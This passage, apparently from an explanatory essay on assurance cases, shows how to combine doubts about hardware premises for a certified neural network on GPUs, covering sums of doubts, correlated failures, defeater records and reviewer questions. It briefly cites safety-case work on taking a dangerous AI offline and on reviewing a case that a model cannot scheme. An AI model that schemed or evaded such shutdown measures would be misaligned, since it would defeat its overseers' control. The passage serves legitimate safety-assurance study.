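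| Races: the kernels have none, and they add each product exactly once | Proved for the PTX | A kernel verifier such as SentryWard | A mistake in the verifier or its memory rules |
| Compilation: the machine code does what the PTX says | Tested | Runs with delays and comparison with a CPU | A case the tests missed |
| Faults: they change at most one answer in ten million | Assumed | Fault rates from training clusters, which may not apply here | The true rate for this service |
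| Configuration: the server still runs the approved versions and settings | Tested | Hashes at start-up and saved inputs every day | A change between checks |

The team can test for a reduced-precision mode with one number, 1 + 2⁻¹². Float32 can hold this number, but a mode that cuts inputs to 11 significant bits turns it into 1. The team fills a matrix with the number and multiplies it by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged. If the result contains ones, the mode is on. The team repeats the test for each layer, because software may not treat all matrix sizes the same way.

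Besides relying on the hardware, the argument assumes that the theorem is correct and that the certifier program, which nobody has formally verified, calculates the bound the theorem describes.

Races and compiler bugs need their own premises because a fault rate doesn't cover them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes random hardware failures, which have measurable rates, from systematic failures in software, and gives a race between two threads as an example of a systematic failure. A race might not affect any of the first million answers and then affect most later answers after an update changes the timing.

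### How the doubts add up

The conclusion can fail only if at least one item in the argument is false. If dᵢ is the probability that item i is false, then

chance that the conclusion fails ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Adding the probabilities that each premise is false can overstate the risk that at least one is false, because it counts a case twice if two premises fail together. It can never understate that risk, and it doesn't require the premises to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this total the sum of doubts in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

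The doubts below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

| Item | Doubt |
|---|---|
| Theorem | 0.01% |
| Certifier program | 1% |
| Arithmetic | 0.5% |
| Accumulation order | 0.1% |
| Races | 0.5% |
| Compilation | 2% |
| Faults | 10% |
| Configuration | 1% |
| Sum | 15.11% |

The chance that at least one item is false is between 10%, the largest single doubt, and 15.11%. The chance that the conclusion is false may be smaller, because a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false.

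Removing all doubt about the theorem would reduce the sum only to 15.10%, so the team would do better to work on faults. The network is small, so it costs little to run every image on a second H100 and send any image on which the two disagree to a person. If this reduces the doubt about faults to 1%, the sum falls to 6.11%, and the largest remaining doubt is about compilation.

The doubt about faults is different from the fault rate. The rate of one answer in ten million is part of the premise, and the doubt is the probability that the premise is false. To combine the two kinds of number, Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

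overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

P is the confidence in the argument, here 93.89%. Suppose certified answers fail once in ten million if the argument is right and once in a thousand if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 16,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Tightening the premise to one fault in a billion would barely change the result.

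A team can also lower the sum by omitting premises. Deleting the fault premise from the original table would lower the total from 15.11% to 5.11% without making the GPU any more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that removing any branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence. They therefore check, before calculating anything, that the premises would guarantee the conclusion if true. The argument would fail this check without the fault premise.

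### When one cause breaks several premises

Some methods multiply the confidences instead of adding the doubts. For the table above, this gives 85.5%, close to the 84.9% from the sum. But multiplying is valid only if the premises fail independently, and hardware premises often don't. A bug in the driver's compiler could make a kernel replace very small results with zero, which would make the arithmetic and compilation premises both false.

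Consider two premises, each with a 10% chance of being false:

| How the failures are related | Chance that both premises hold | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% |
| One cause breaks both | 90% | 10% |
| They never fail together | 80% | 0% |

If an argument needs two premises and we are 90% confident in each, multiplying gives 81% confidence that both hold. That figure is too low when their failures share a cause and slightly too high when they never fail together. Adding the two 10% doubts and subtracting the total from 100% shows that the confidence should be at least 80% in every case.

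Multiplying probabilities is much more dangerous when one item is a backup for another. If each has a 10% chance of failing, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail, but a shared cause would make the chance 10%. The laboratory's second H100 is a backup against hardware faults, because the two chips are unlikely to have the same defect, but not against a compiler bug, because both run the same machine code. If there is a 2% chance that the code was compiled incorrectly, multiplying would give a 0.04% chance that both copies are wrong, when the chance is still 2%.

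In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two are independent and sufficiently different, and get about 89.5%. That penalty seems too large, since the result is lower than the 95% from tests alone, but it shows how much the combined confidence depends on independence.

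Multiplying probabilities is correct when each one already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week. It puts the chance of detecting a new kind of cyberattack in time at 48%, of then updating the safety case at 81%, and of then removing the system at 56%, which gives about 22% overall. The laboratory could likewise multiply the chance that the approved driver is installed by the chance that this driver, if installed, compiled the kernel correctly.

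### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues also calculated that 95% confidence in a small, seven-component part of a cyber-misuse safety case would require 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete case.

Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, had earlier examined 12 ways of calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. With one method, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though the argument depended on a complete list. Averaging can also obscure weak premises. The average confidence in the laboratory's eight items is 98.1%, even though the argument needs all of them and one has only 90%.

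Bloomfield and Rushby reply that those methods use a single number to judge both whether an argument is logical and how strong it is. They themselves check the logic first, so they would reject an argument whose hazard list had a 0.01% chance of being complete before calculating anything. They also argue that words can mislead as easily as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, officials took "fair chance" to mean different things. But they acknowledge that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

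Bloomfield and Rushby report that participants in the study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". The study describes a way to avoid probabilities by counting resolved doubts, so a team that has resolved three of four writes 3|4. The count is easy to check, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by contrast, bases confidence on both how serious the doubts are and how many the team has dealt with.

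In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the sum of doubts and the product of confidences for general use, because neither method considers why each claim supports the conclusion. In their later report, three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% can give a combined confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the claims are related. The sum of doubts still suits a list of hardware premises, because the argument needs every one of them.

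Their main method is to look for specific doubts, which they call defeaters, and answer each one. If a doubt turns out to be justified, the team changes the system or the argument. If not, the team records why. It can leave a doubt open only after showing that the remaining risk is negligible. The work is finished when no credible new information would change the decision. In the laboratory, the record might look like this:

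| Doubt | What the team found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A reduced-precision mode may be on for some layers | Every layer passed the test with 1 + 2⁻¹² | Recorded as answered |
| The driver may recompile the kernels after an update | It can, because the program includes PTX | Ship only the tested machine code |
| A faulty GPU may give wrong answers for weeks | Daily checks could miss it | Run every image on a second GPU |
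| Both GPUs may make the same wrong calculation | Unlikely for random defects, but possible | Left open, with the risk assessed and accepted by a named person |

Bloomfield and Rushby judge a piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Agreement between the laboratory's two H100s is about equally likely whether or not the compilation is correct, so it is very weak evidence about the compiler. Suppose the team compares the kernel's results with those of a separately written CPU program. If the two would match 99% of the time when the compilation is correct but only 5% of the time when it isn't, a match is about 20 times as likely under correct compilation. Those percentages are invented, but even a rough estimate would be enough for the team to choose which test to run.

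The specific doubts are more useful to a decision-maker than a claim of 93.89% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little and that the purpose is to compare arguments or parts of one argument. The laboratory's table serves that purpose well enough, since it shows that work on faults would help far more than work on the theorem.

### A language-model case that rests on tests alone

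Suppose a developer argues that a language model rarely gives harmful answers because it rarely did so in tests. There is no theorem, so the case doesn't need a hardware model. Most of the laboratory's premises change:

| Premise | In a case that rests on tests |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic follows the float32 rules | No longer needed, because the tests include the chip's actual rounding |
| The rounding bound covers every order | No longer needed, but a new order can change the answers |
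| The kernels have no races | Still needed, because tests cover only the timings that occurred |
| The compiler is faithful | No longer needed for the machine code that the developer tested |
| Faults are rare enough | Still needed, because a chip can fail after the tests |
| The configuration is unchanged | More important |

A software update that changes only the order in which numbers are added leaves the laboratory's certificates valid, but no theorem bounds its effect on the language model's answers. The developer therefore has to keep the tested configuration or support the premise that the test results transfer to the new one. The safety case also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users send and that the scorer recognises harmful answers.

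Passing tests is also weaker evidence of future reliability when there is no other reason to trust a system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that after n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. On that basis, showing that an aircraft system has at most one critical failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft makers can rely on less testing because they already have strong reasons to believe that the design has no serious faults. If they are 95% confident of that before testing, n hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours.

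That confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for systems built with machine learning. A language-model developer may therefore be unable to claim the tenfold benefit. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, similarly warns that testing has practical limits when nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions or fully specify what it should do. It recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI itself.

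A safety case based on tests can also have common causes of failure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists, in a table of doubts about its own safety case, that two claims depend on the same proxy evaluation. If that evaluation measures the wrong thing, both claims lose their support. The same would happen if a developer ran every safety test through one misconfigured server.

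### Questions for a reviewer

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask developers which parts of a safety case they consider weakest, and ideally form their own view first to reduce bias. DeepMind's case had no analysis of which claims were most critical or how much confidence each one needed. For an argument that depends on hardware, a reviewer can ask:

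- What exactly does the claim promise, for which inputs and in which configuration?
- If every listed premise were true, would the conclusion have to be true? If not, what is missing?
- Which premises has someone proved, which has someone tested, which come from the vendor's documents, and which are assumptions?
- Does the proof cover the code that runs, or an earlier form such as PTX?
- Which premise is the weakest, and what would it cost to strengthen it?
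- Could one driver, compiler or chip design break several premises at once? Does the backup share that component?
- Would the test results have looked different if the premise had been false?
- Do the fault rates come from this type of chip and this kind of work?
- If the case rests on tests, did they run with the chips, software and batch sizes that users get?
- Which doubts remain open, who accepted the risk, and what could happen if the doubts are justified?
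- What result would make the team withdraw the claim, and who is watching for it?
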